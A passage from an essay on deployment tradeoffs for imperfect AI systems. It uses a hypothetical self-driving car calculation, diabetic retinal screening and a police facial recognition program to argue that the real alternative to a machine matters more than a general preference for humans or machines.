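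A simpler invented case shows where the argument could fail. Suppose self-driving cars could take over a share of traffic in which human drivers now cause 100 deaths a year. Today's cars would prevent 20 of these deaths each year, and a better version, available in five years, would prevent 80. Waiting for the better version would result in 100 more deaths. But suppose early release led to a scandal that kept all such cars off the road for two years just as the better version became available. That would result in 160 more deaths. Waiting would then be safer only if the probability of the scandal was above 62.5%. If experience on the road also made the cars improve faster, the probability would have to be higher still.

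The alternative to the machine therefore matters more than a general preference for people or machines. For the many people with diabetes who skip their eye examinations, the alternative to an imperfect retinal network is no examination. Requiring the network to outperform the best specialists before anyone may use it would mostly harm these patients. In the case of the police search program, Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the same company already had newer versions while forces were still using 5.5. Raising the cut-off also required no new technology. A stricter limit on false matches would have lost police some leads, but they would not have had to wait for a safer machine.
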